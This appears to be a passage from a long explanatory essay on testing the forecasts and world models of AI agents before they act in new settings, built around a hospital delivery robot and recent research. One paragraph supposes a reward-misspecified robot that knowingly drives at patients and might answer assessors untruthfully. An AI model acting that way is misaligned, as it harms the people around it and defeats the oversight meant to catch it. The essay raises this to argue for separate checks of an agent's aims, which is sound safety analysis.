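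A model's overall score can hide large differences between topics. Li, Li and Cong found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 overall on prediction-market questions, but 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics. An earlier version, Opus 4.1, scored 0.102 on the same geopolitics questions. The gap between the two models on geopolitics may be partly luck, since there were only 34 questions, but an assessor who needed geopolitical forecasts could not detect it from their overall scores, which differ by 0.009.

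### Conformal prediction

Some of the robot's forecasts are ranges, such as 30 to 110 seconds for a lift to arrive. Conformal prediction turns a model's best guesses into ranges that contain the true value a chosen fraction of the time.

To get a 90 percent range, developers run the model on 99 lift calls it was not trained on and record how far off each guess was. They sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 40 seconds. The range for the next call is the model's guess plus or minus 40 seconds. If that call is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest.

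With *n* past errors and a chosen error rate α, developers take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The resulting range *C*(*X*) for a new case *X* with true value *Y* then satisfies

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α.

This is the coverage guarantee, and CPNav offers the same type of guarantee for robots searching unfamiliar rooms. It holds however bad the model is, because a bad model gets wide ranges. A lift forecast of "between zero and twenty minutes" may have excellent coverage but be too wide to be useful.

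The guarantee also applies only to the average over all calls. If three-quarters of calls come at quiet times and the ranges cover 98 percent of those, coverage at busy times can be as low as 66 percent while overall coverage stays at 90 percent.

The argument about ranks fails when the setting changes. If the new hospital's lifts are slower, most errors may exceed 40 seconds. Coverage could then fall to almost any level without any change in the ranges. Developers can restore the guarantee by collecting errors in the new building, as long as the lifts keep behaving as they did during the collection.

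An old threshold can also be too strict, keeping a robot safe in its new hospital only by preventing it from moving. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a related method that lets a language model answer only when its uncertainty is below a certified threshold. With a threshold from one multiple-choice test, Qwen and Gemma models could not answer any questions on another. The method also certified no answers when transferred between two sets of open-ended questions, even when the researchers added labelled examples from the new set.

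### When confidence starts to track errors

An agent that acts when it is confident and otherwise uses its fallback depends on resolution more than on calibration. Its confidence must be lower when it is about to be wrong than when it is about to be right, even if the confidence values don't match its actual accuracy. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied when this holds in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*.

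Gaus and his co-authors tested a neural network on three datasets where it had to recognise what a person is doing from video or body-worn sensors. The network was right about 46 percent of the time on GTEA, which has 20 kinds of activity, 63.5 percent on EGO4D, which has seven, and 96.5 percent on iAssist, which has eight. They also made weaker versions by retraining the network on between 5 and 70 percent of the training data, three times for each amount. They measured the rank correlation ρ between the network's uncertainty and its errors, and counted a network as competent for gating if ρ was reliably above zero in all three training runs and varied little between them.

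Confidence was a weak and unstable guide to errors until networks reached about 33 percent accuracy on GTEA, 58 percent on EGO4D and 70 percent on iAssist. These thresholds differ too much for an assessor to apply one to a new task, and Gaus and colleagues do not present them as universal constants. The results also suggest that when an agent enters a new setting, its accuracy may drop and its confidence may stop being informative at the same time.

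Above those levels, the choice of uncertainty measure hardly mattered. Gaus and colleagues compared seven measures. Four were simple formulas applied to the network's output probabilities, two were based on running the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and one was based on three separately trained networks. On EGO4D, ρ ranged only from 0.264 to 0.300. When all seven measures let the robot act equally often, each of the other six led to the same decision as the simplest one on at least 97.8 percent of inputs.

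The threshold mattered much more than the choice of confidence measure. When the network acted only on the tenth of EGO4D inputs about which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 36.5 to 19.9 percent, while switching between two of the simple formulas changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A simulated robot that had to steer through a passage showed the same pattern. Its collision rate rose from 7 to 35 percent as looser thresholds let it act more often, but the measures gave similar results when the robot acted equally often. That simulation is weak evidence about real driving, because the researchers assigned activities to the directions left, straight and right arbitrarily. The right threshold for a real gate depends on how much harm errors and delays would cause.

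Gaus and colleagues also tested the network on EGO4D with half the video frames removed. ρ stayed at about 0.30, so confidence still ranked errors as well as before. They report that a fixed threshold cut the error rate on these inputs from 38.8 to 11.5 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the 19.9 percent error rate on the most confident tenth of undamaged inputs, so the stable ranking is the safer finding to rely on. On GTEA, where the network was barely competent, the threshold brought no improvement.

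They then left a fifth of the activities out of training and checked whether uncertainty was higher when those activities appeared. The AUROC was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on EGO4D, where 0.5 is chance. On EGO4D the network was more confident about the left-out activities than about familiar ones, probably because it matched them to the nearest activity in its training data. The AUROC rose to 0.67 when the left-out activities were the rarest ones. A robot with the same weakness might classify a floor-scrubbing machine as a cart with high confidence.

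### AI systems in forecasting contests

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as skilled people. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs regular contests in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, and most of the successful bots search the news before answering. The organisers combine ten professionals into one team and the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions into another.

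In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, which is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four individual places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The result also depends on picking good bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

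The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he has also been working with an AI forecasting company. When he wrote that piece in August, bots were in first, fourth and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

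The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different contest. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts were made in July 2024 by people working largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair, and the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. The Metaculus comparison avoids the age problem because its professionals forecast in the same season as the bots.

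These contests show that software can forecast events it has never encountered, provided that the events resemble past ones and the press covers them. The press does not cover the everyday details of a particular setting, such as how the lifts in a hospital are running.

### Confidence on unfamiliar problems

Language models do much worse when they have to forecast their own success on hard, unfamiliar problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of resolving. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success and then tried to resolve it. After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7 percent, but it resolved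 nine, or 10.3 percent.

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50 percent every time. A constant forecast of 10 percent would have scored about 0.09. The forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75 percent, and five of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes. The model also chose the problems, which probably made it look more overconfident, because selecting tasks that seem likely to succeed tends to favor those whose chances have been overestimated.

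People can correct miscalibrated probabilities once they know the outcomes. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had language models forecast whether cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of trials, and its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always stating the base rate. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, improved the score to 0.148. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) found a similar problem when models had to predict from training data whether another model would misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as a forecaster trained on known outcomes, with an AUROC of 0.785 against 0.801, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.206 against 0.134.

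Outcomes help less when a model's confidence no longer ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's confidence could decide when it should look up medical literature before answering. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the model, Qwen2.5-32B, was right 72.2 percent of the time, and its confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.781. On specialist questions it was right 14.8 percent of the time, and the AUROC was 0.506, where 0.5 is chance level. The paper calls the exam confidence "well calibrated", but AUROC measures only ranking, so these figures don't show whether it is.

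Looking up literature raised accuracy on the specialist questions by 11.2 points. The model's confidence did not help in deciding when to look something up, and the best policy was to do so every time. Five methods of correcting the confidence scores raised the AUROC to 0.507 at most. Five newer and larger models did little better, with AUROCs between 0.408 and 0.614 on 200 specialist questions. None of these models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

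Training can improve calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, and this also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, though not fully. General progress in AI is a less dependable way to improve it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

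A few weeks of outcomes in the new hospital would be enough to correct the delivery robot if it regularly forecasts a 60 percent chance that a corridor is blocked when the right figure is 10 percent. But if its forecasts are no higher for blocked corridors than for clear ones, the same correction would make it forecast the base rate every time, like forecaster A.

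## Forecasting the effects of one's own actions

The delivery robot could watch a corridor from a charging station and learn when meal carts block it. But it would not know how people react when it drives in. They might step aside, stop to look at it or turn back, and they do none of this while it is parked.

### Watching a corridor and entering it

An observational forecast gives P(*Y* | *X* = *x*), the probability of an event *Y* when the forecaster has observed that *X* has the value *x*. An interventional forecast gives the probability of *Y* if somebody sets *X* to *x*, regardless of what would normally have determined *X*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)). An agent choosing an action needs interventional forecasts, because its choice sets the value of *X*.

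The two can differ even if people treat the robot exactly like a porter's cart. Suppose a narrow corridor is busy half the time. Porters look before they enter, so 90 of every 100 cart trips happen when it is quiet. A cart causes a jam on 5 percent of trips in quiet periods and 60 percent in busy ones. A robot that watches the porters will find that

P(jam | cart enters) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105.

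If the robot then enters on a fixed timetable, half of its trips will fall in busy periods, so

P(jam | do(enter)) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.325.

A forecast of 10.5 percent is perfectly calibrated for the porters' trips and about three times too low for the robot's.

The robot could have worked out the higher figure without entering, provided it had recorded whether the corridor was busy on each trip. It would take the frequency of jams in each condition *z* and weight it by how often that condition occurs:

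P(jam | do(enter)) = Σ P(jam | enter, *z*) P(*z*).

This works only if *z* includes everything that influences both the porters' decision to enter and the chance of a jam. It also assumes that people react to a robot as they do to a cart, but the Danish porters who locked robots in rooms presumably did not treat other porters that way.

### Forecasts about actions never taken

Suppose the robot forecasts a 10 percent chance of a jam if it takes the pharmacy corridor and 40 percent if it takes the main one. It takes the pharmacy corridor. The assessor can score the 10 percent forecast but not the other, because nobody knows what would have happened in the main corridor. If the robot always avoids the main corridor because it overestimates the chance of a jam there, it could build an excellent record without anyone discovering the mistake.

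Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that collecting more records of an agent's run does not always reveal why it achieved less than it could have. If the agent plans with a world model, the loss may come from poor planning or from a wrong model. They construct a family of environments in which the same total loss *c* divides differently between these causes, yet the agent's records are identical however long it runs. Any estimate of the loss due to planning must therefore have an expected error of at least *c*/2 in some of these environments. The world model can even be exact for every action the agent takes and wrong only about actions it never tries.

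The assessor can avoid this problem by choosing some of the robot's actions at random. If a coin toss decides between two routes on supervised trips, the assessor can score the forecasts for each route on about half the trips, and those trips will be a fair sample of conditions in the building. This is acceptable only where failures do little harm, so it should not be used to decide, for example, whether the robot joins a patient's bed in a lift.

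Even random trips do not reveal what would have happened on a particular trip if the robot had acted differently. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows this with an example that can be adapted to two hospital corridors, each blocked half the time. In one hospital, both corridors are always blocked at the same time, while in another, exactly one is blocked at any moment. Records of single trips look the same in both hospitals, with a 50 percent success rate on each route. But when the robot gets through one corridor, the other is also clear in the first hospital and blocked in the second. The assessor should therefore ask what an action will cause, which a trip can test, rather than what a different action would have caused.

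### How errors grow over many steps

Most world models predict one step ahead. To forecast further, the software feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were an observation, so early errors affect all later predictions.

Suppose the robot forecasts its position every half second, and each step adds a new error of 1 centimetre. Each step also multiplies the existing error by some factor *L*. After *H* steps, the error in centimetres is

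*e* = 1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹.

Ten seconds is 20 steps, which gives the following errors.

| *L* | Error after one step | Error after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| 1 | 1 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 1 cm | 187 cm |

*L* might be below 1 if the robot steers by following a wall, which corrects small deviations. It might be above 1 in a crowd. If the predicted position is slightly wrong, the model may predict that a nurse will pass on the left when she will pass on the right, and its later predictions will build on that mistake. All three models in the table have the same accuracy one step ahead, so an assessor has to score forecasts as far ahead as the robot plans.

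The robot observes its surroundings every half second and replaces its predictions with what it finds. Long forecasts matter most when it can't easily undo an action, for example after the lift doors have closed behind it.

Zhu and colleagues give a general limit on how much these errors can matter. Suppose that each step of a plan earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the model's probability for any next event is wrong by at most ε. Its forecast of the total reward over *H* steps can then be wrong by at most

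½ *H* (*H* − 1) ε.

With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.45 for a ten-step plan and 49.5, nearly half of the largest possible total, for a hundred-step plan. It grows roughly with the square of the plan's length. This is the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

They use this limit to decide when an agent may follow its world model. The agent keeps its usual behaviour unless the model predicts an improvement larger than the possible error. The forecasts for the new and the usual behaviour may each be wrong by up to 0.45, so a new ten-step plan would have to look better by more than 0.9. No single level of accuracy is enough for every decision, because even a tiny error can reverse the choice between two nearly equal routes. Errors about things irrelevant to the decision don't affect it, even when they are large.

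### Ways of testing a world model

Researchers test world models in several ways, each of which has an equivalent in the hospital.

| Test | Hospital version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state accuracy | Predict where people will be half a second after the robot moves | Does not show how errors grow |
| Multi-step rollout | Predict the next ten seconds from a starting point and a list of commands | Covers only the command sequences that somebody tried |
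| Detection of changed rules | Change how a door works and record when the robot notices | Covers only the changes that somebody staged |
| Agreement with real success rates | Run several policies in the model and in the building, and compare how often each succeeds | Needs many real trips |

Next-state accuracy needs a definition when the prediction is an image, because a predicted image will never exactly match the real one. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, count a prediction as correct if the real next image is the closest match to it among a set of candidates. They tested world models in simulated environments with hidden rules. Under one rule, the command to go up might move the agent sideways, and the current image doesn't show this.

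Yan and colleagues gave each model up to 256 records from the new environment, each containing an image, a random action and the image that followed. They did not retrain the models. In an environment called KeyDoor, these records improved next-state accuracy by 75.7 percentage points more for the model with the most training than for the one with the least. The benefit depended on keeping each action paired with its own outcome. A robot that has never entered the corridor can't get these pairs from a video of it.

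Researchers often report the correlation between simulated and real success rates, but this can be misleading for a gate. If three policies succeed on 90, 80 and 70 percent of simulated trips and on 60, 50 and 40 percent of real ones, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is 30 percentage points too high. Someone using the simulation would pick the best policy but greatly overestimate how often it succeeds.

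*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 160 benchmarks and finds only four that turn a prediction into an action the robot then executes.

### Exploring an unknown environment and then answering questions

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose WorldTest, a procedure close to the one the requirement needs. An agent first explores an unknown environment with no goal or reward, and may reset it any number of times. When the agent decides it is ready, it moves to a test in a modified version of the environment. The agent knows the type of test in advance but not the details.

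AutumnBench applies this to 43 small grid worlds, with three tests for each. Some resemble old video games, and others simulate things like plant growth. In the prediction test, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence of events and picks the correct final image from six options. In the change test, one rule of the world changes, and the agent must report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one. In the planning test, it must arrange part of the grid as specified.

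Humans scored 90.2 percent. Of the five AI models in the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 27.5 percent. Warrier and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9 percent overall. It scored 55.8 percent on planning and 44.2 percent on prediction (guessing would give about 17 percent), but only 19.8 percent on detecting changed rules, which a robot would need to do if a hospital altered its doors after the assessment.

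For the human figure, Warrier and colleagues gave each problem to 20 people and used the 80th-percentile score, rather than the average, to represent an engaged participant. A pass-or-fail problem would therefore count as solved even if only a quarter of the participants solved it. The models had one attempt at each problem, so the comparison favours people, though probably not by enough to explain a 50-point gap.

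People also explored differently from the models. They used 12.5 percent of their actions to reset the world and a similar share to wait and watch, while every model used less than 7 percent for both combined. After a reset, people often repeated their actions with a small variation, as in an experiment. They triggered 92.5 percent of each world's rules on average, compared with 69 to 83 percent for the five models. For four of the five models, scores were significantly higher in worlds where the model had triggered more of the rules.

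These scores are now old. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that current language models do well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules, when suitable software manages their interaction with the game. After recognising a level's main rules, people took a further 95.1 actions on average to finish it, while the models took 49.2. The 39.9 percent score is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, although ARC-AGI-3 is a different test and does not show how they would score on AutumnBench.

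### Qwen-AgentWorld

Software agents also forecast the effects of their actions, sometimes without being asked. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained a language model to predict how a computer environment responds to an action, such as what a terminal prints after a command. During this training, the model made one prediction at a time and used no tools. The team then gave it ordinary agent tasks.

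One set of tasks was Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works by typing commands. The team searched the model's written reasoning for turns in which it explicitly predicted what would happen next. They counted a prediction as correct if its meaning agreed with the environment's response. The training raised prediction accuracy from 69.9 to 78.3 percent, and task success rose from 33.25 to 39.55 percent.

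In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before training, the model predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking the recipient. It kept changing the delivery settings until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients and completed the task.

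Task performance also rose on the other six benchmarks, with gains ranging from 3.4 points on repairing software to 12.8 on collecting information from the web. Three of the benchmarks covered kinds of task absent from the prediction training, and performance on those rose by 9.0 to 11.3 points.

The 78.3 percent figure covers only turns in which the model chose to make a prediction. The two versions of the model probably also faced different situations, because their earlier actions differed. The team scored the predictions as right or wrong, without probabilities, so the result does not show whether the model is calibrated.

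The Qwen team attributes the better task performance to better prediction. But *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller model kept most of its gains in a simulated household even when trained on the wrong outcomes.

The team also built AgentWorldBench, a direct test of prediction in which a judge rates predicted responses in seven kinds of environment. Their largest model averaged 58.71 points, barely ahead of GPT-5.4, which averaged 58.25 and which OpenAI has since replaced. As with the prediction-market questions, there were large differences within the average. The best score for predicting search results was 37.82, compared with 59.18 for terminal output.

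A simpler forecast can already serve as a limited check before an agent acts. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict whether its own call to a software tool would succeed. It was right 93.6 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent for always giving the more common answer. The model can draft several calls, submit the one it considers most likely to work, and decline if none looks good. This suits actions like payments, which the agent can't keep retrying until one works.

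### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Many agents state no forecasts. For example, a robot trained by trial and error may have a policy that turns camera images directly into wheel commands. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that such an agent must still contain a world model if it is competent at a wide enough range of goals.

Their theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always observes the current state fully and has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching the pharmacy and then the lift, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

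Let *P* be the probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. The theorem states that anyone who can query the agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* of this probability, with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals with 11 subgoals and 0.06 for goals with 101. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error at 101 subgoals is about 0.005, five times the probability, so an agent could be competent in this sense and know almost nothing about a rare hazard.

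The proof works by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when the robot approaches. The robot gets a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left now, then approach the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times;
- turn right now, then approach the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

As *k* increases, the better choice changes from turning right to turning left. The chance of at most six openings is 35 percent and of at most seven is 62 percent, so the best possible agent switches when *k* reaches 7. The extraction method subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of approaches, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. More approaches would give a closer estimate. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the error limit depends on δ.

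An assessor can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome. The method uses only the agent's first choice in each case, so the assessor could question the robot's software while the robot stays parked.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With the length setting for the test goals at 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, and only the proof covers agents without an explicit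 one.

An agent that pursues only immediate results is an exception. It needs to know which action is most likely to open the door, but not how likely that action is to succeed, so the probability can't be determined from its choices. For other agents, the theorem shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Agents that move to new settings face a further limit. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Similarly, the robot that had only encountered doors with a porter present could do its work without knowing whether they opened for it or for the porter's badge.

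### When the agent observes only part of its surroundings

Nayebi extends the theorem to more realistic agents. His version allows agents that choose partly at random, and it requires good performance only on average over the test goals. It also uses bets. Suppose one option wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse option 8 percent of the time wins 75.2 percent of its bets, which is 6 percent below the best possible rate. An assessor who measures a 6 percent shortfall can therefore calculate that the agent picked wrongly 8 percent of the time. When the odds are nearly even, wrong picks lower the win rate so little that the assessor can infer almost nothing from the shortfall.

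If taking an action in the environment is equivalent to setting that action from outside, the recovered model contains interventional probabilities, so it predicts what the agent's actions cause.

Real agents rarely observe everything. A closed door looks the same to the robot whether or not a nurse is about to push a bed through it, so each choice the robot makes reflects a mixture of the hidden possibilities. Different hidden rules can then produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length, so an assessor can no longer recover the environment's true rules from an agent's good performance.

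Nayebi proves that an agent that bets well on future events must keep track of the differences in its past observations that clearly change what will happen next. For example, if a nurse went through a door with an empty trolley a minute ago, she may soon come back. To bet well on whether the door will open, a robot must treat this situation differently from one in which nobody has passed. An assessor can test for this by showing the robot the same current image after different histories and checking whether its choices change.

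### Testing an agent that states no forecasts

The assessor can't use the theorem to certify the delivery robot in its new hospital, because the theorem assumes the robot is competent there, which is still in doubt. But Richens and colleagues also describe a version that assumes only that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model. The same method then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. The assessor could compare the recovered model with outcomes from supervised trips. If the robot's choices imply that a door opens 90 percent of the time, but it opens on only 12 of 40 approaches, the robot's implicit forecast was wrong.

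This would take a lot of work, because even the test environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and a hospital has far more. An assessor would have to select a few dozen that matter for safety, such as whether people stop when the robot enters a crossing. The robot must also accept unusual goals. A language-model agent can be given these goals in words, but a delivery robot's software may accept only a destination.

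An assessor can also mistake a preference for a belief. A robot that avoids left turns for an unrelated reason would switch too late in the bet about the door, and the assessor would overestimate how often it expects the door to open. The assessor could detect this by asking each question again with the turns swapped.

It would be easier to attach a separate world model to the robot and score that model's forecasts, but the robot may not use them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that language-model agents rarely used a world model that was available to them.

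The assessor can also use staged tests like those in AutumnBench, which score only what the agent does. After the robot has explored a ward under supervision, staff could switch off an automatic door and check whether the robot waits at the door, takes another route or calls for help. These tests need no access to the robot's software, but each one covers only a small part of what the robot has learned about the building.

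## The argument for the requirement, premise by premise

Every test of the delivery robot's forecasts takes time, and until the robot passes, porters have to do its work. The argument for making it wait has four premises:

1. Much of the harm that agents do in unfamiliar settings comes from wrong expectations about what their actions will do.
2. An agent that cannot forecast the effects of its actions cannot reliably avoid harmful ones.
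3. A good forecasting record in a setting is evidence about how the agent will act there later.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the cost of waiting.

None of these holds everywhere, so the argument is stronger for some agents and settings than for others.

### Wrong expectations and wrong aims

New drivers are useful evidence for the first premise because they can control a car and know the rules but have met few traffic situations. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) reviews a survey of 911 American high-school students who had recently started driving. Their collision rate fell from 3.2 per 10,000 miles during their first 250 miles to about 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000. Conventional driver training, which concentrates on controlling the vehicle, has little or no direct effect on collisions. But after about 1,000 miles, new drivers' skin responses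 to hazards in video clips start to resemble those of people with at least three years' experience, which suggests they have learned what to expect.

People also cause harm that they foresee. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes, but that includes speeding and impaired driving as well as misjudging other drivers. Helman and colleagues distinguish driving skill from driving style (how people choose to drive) and cite a 1974 finding that licensed racing drivers had worse records on public roads than ordinary drivers. Still, new drivers in Britain reported more violations, such as speeding, over their first three years even as their collision risk fell, so inexperience probably caused more of their early collisions than recklessness did.

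An agent with the wrong aims becomes more dangerous as its forecasts improve. Suppose the robot's developers rewarded it only for deliveries per hour. If it can predict which patients will jump aside when it approaches at speed, it can save time by driving at them. A robot that can't predict this might slow down for everyone. The requirement would then allow only the more dangerous robot to act.

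Recorded forecasts offer some protection, because an assessor who reads that patients will jump aside can refuse permission. But this works only if the assessor asks about patients and the robot answers truthfully. The requirement can therefore protect against harm that comes from ignorance of the new building, such as skidding on a waxed floor or blocking a lift that a patient's bed needs, but not against an agent that foresees harm and is indifferent to it or wants it. Protecting against such an agent takes a separate check of its aims, which a hospital might skip if it treated the forecasting test as proof of general safety.

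### Thermostats and bumpers

To choose the less harmful of two actions other than by luck, an agent needs some information about what each would lead to. Richens and colleagues support this for agents that are competent at a wide range of goals by proving that such agents must contain a world model. Simpler machines seem to be counterexamples. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. A robot that stops whenever something comes within a metre will avoid most collisions without forecasting anything.

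These rules work because a designer made the forecasts beforehand. The thermostat's designer expected the heating to warm the room that contains the thermometer. If an installer connects the thermostat to a radiator in the next room, the radiator will overheat that room and never switch off. The one-metre rule assumes that the robot can stop within a metre, which may be false on a waxed floor. Somebody still has to check such assumptions in a new setting, but for a simple controller an engineer can do this with simple measurements, so there is little reason to demand forecasts from the machine itself.

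### Objective mismatch

A more serious problem for the second premise is that better forecasts don't always produce better actions, even when the agent uses them. Researchers know this from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and then uses the model to choose actions that earn reward. The developers first choose the model's parameters θ to maximise

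Σ log *p*_θ(*s*′ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ),

the log-likelihood of the observed next states *s*′ given the earlier states *s* and actions *a*. The agent then chooses the actions for which the model predicts the highest total reward,

E[Σ *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)].

The reward *r* does not appear in the first formula, so training puts no special weight on the predictions that matter for earning it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole. The models' likelihood on data covering the full range of situations had no clear relation to the reward the agent earned.

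They also showed that a small error in a model can sharply reduce an agent's reward. They took a model with which the agent earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to make the agent do worse without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Planning can make such errors worse. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong. If the delivery robot's model wrongly predicts that one corridor is always clear, the robot will keep choosing that corridor.

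By 2023, researchers had proposed enough remedies for objective mismatch that *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorted them into categories. But the problem persists in recent world models that predict a compressed representation of the next image. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) gave one such model five more rounds of training on a task of pushing a block to a target. The first round cut one-step prediction error by 32 percent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 percent. The next four cut the remaining error by 11 percent, but success rose by only 0.2 points. Across the 15 versions saved after the first round or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

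Success stopped rising even where it had room to improve. When the block started in a place that was rare in the training data, success rose from 80 percent before the extra training to 89 percent after the first round, then rose no further. In a second environment, where an agent moves between two rooms, extra training cut prediction error by 93 percent without a detectable change in success. Each evaluation used only 50 trials, so Cheung and He could not have detected improvements smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points.

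Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of the same type of model in the two-room environment. More accurate versions did better when the goal was 25 steps away, but at 100 steps the least accurate version reached it in 80 percent of trials, compared with 26 and 14 percent for the others. These results come from single training runs on a very simple task. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), concludes that the failure at long distances comes from the planner's objective and that the model needs no improvement. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also separates these two possible causes, by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. According to the paper, planning with a world model works only if the imagined sequence of actions ends near the target.

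An accurate model is therefore not enough for good control, and beyond some point extra accuracy may not help. But the second premise is only that an agent needs adequate forecasts to avoid harm reliably, and these experiments mostly compare models that already predict fairly well. One of Singh's models is harder to reconcile with this premise, because it made the worst one-step predictions but planned best over long distances. This suggests that an assessor who scores only one-step predictions may reject a useful agent.

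An assessor can reduce the mismatch by scoring the forecasts that decisions depend on. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as a colour that has no effect. Wang and colleagues define decision-relevant prediction error as the average over many starting points of

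(1/*H*) Σₜ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*ŝ*ₜⱼ − *s*ₜⱼ)²,

where *ŝ*ₜⱼ is the model's prediction of number *j* at step *t*, *s*ₜⱼ is its true value, and *H* is the number of steps. The weight *w*ⱼ is the average change in the value of the situation, meaning how much reward the agent can still expect, when only number *j* changes. It is zero for the distractions.

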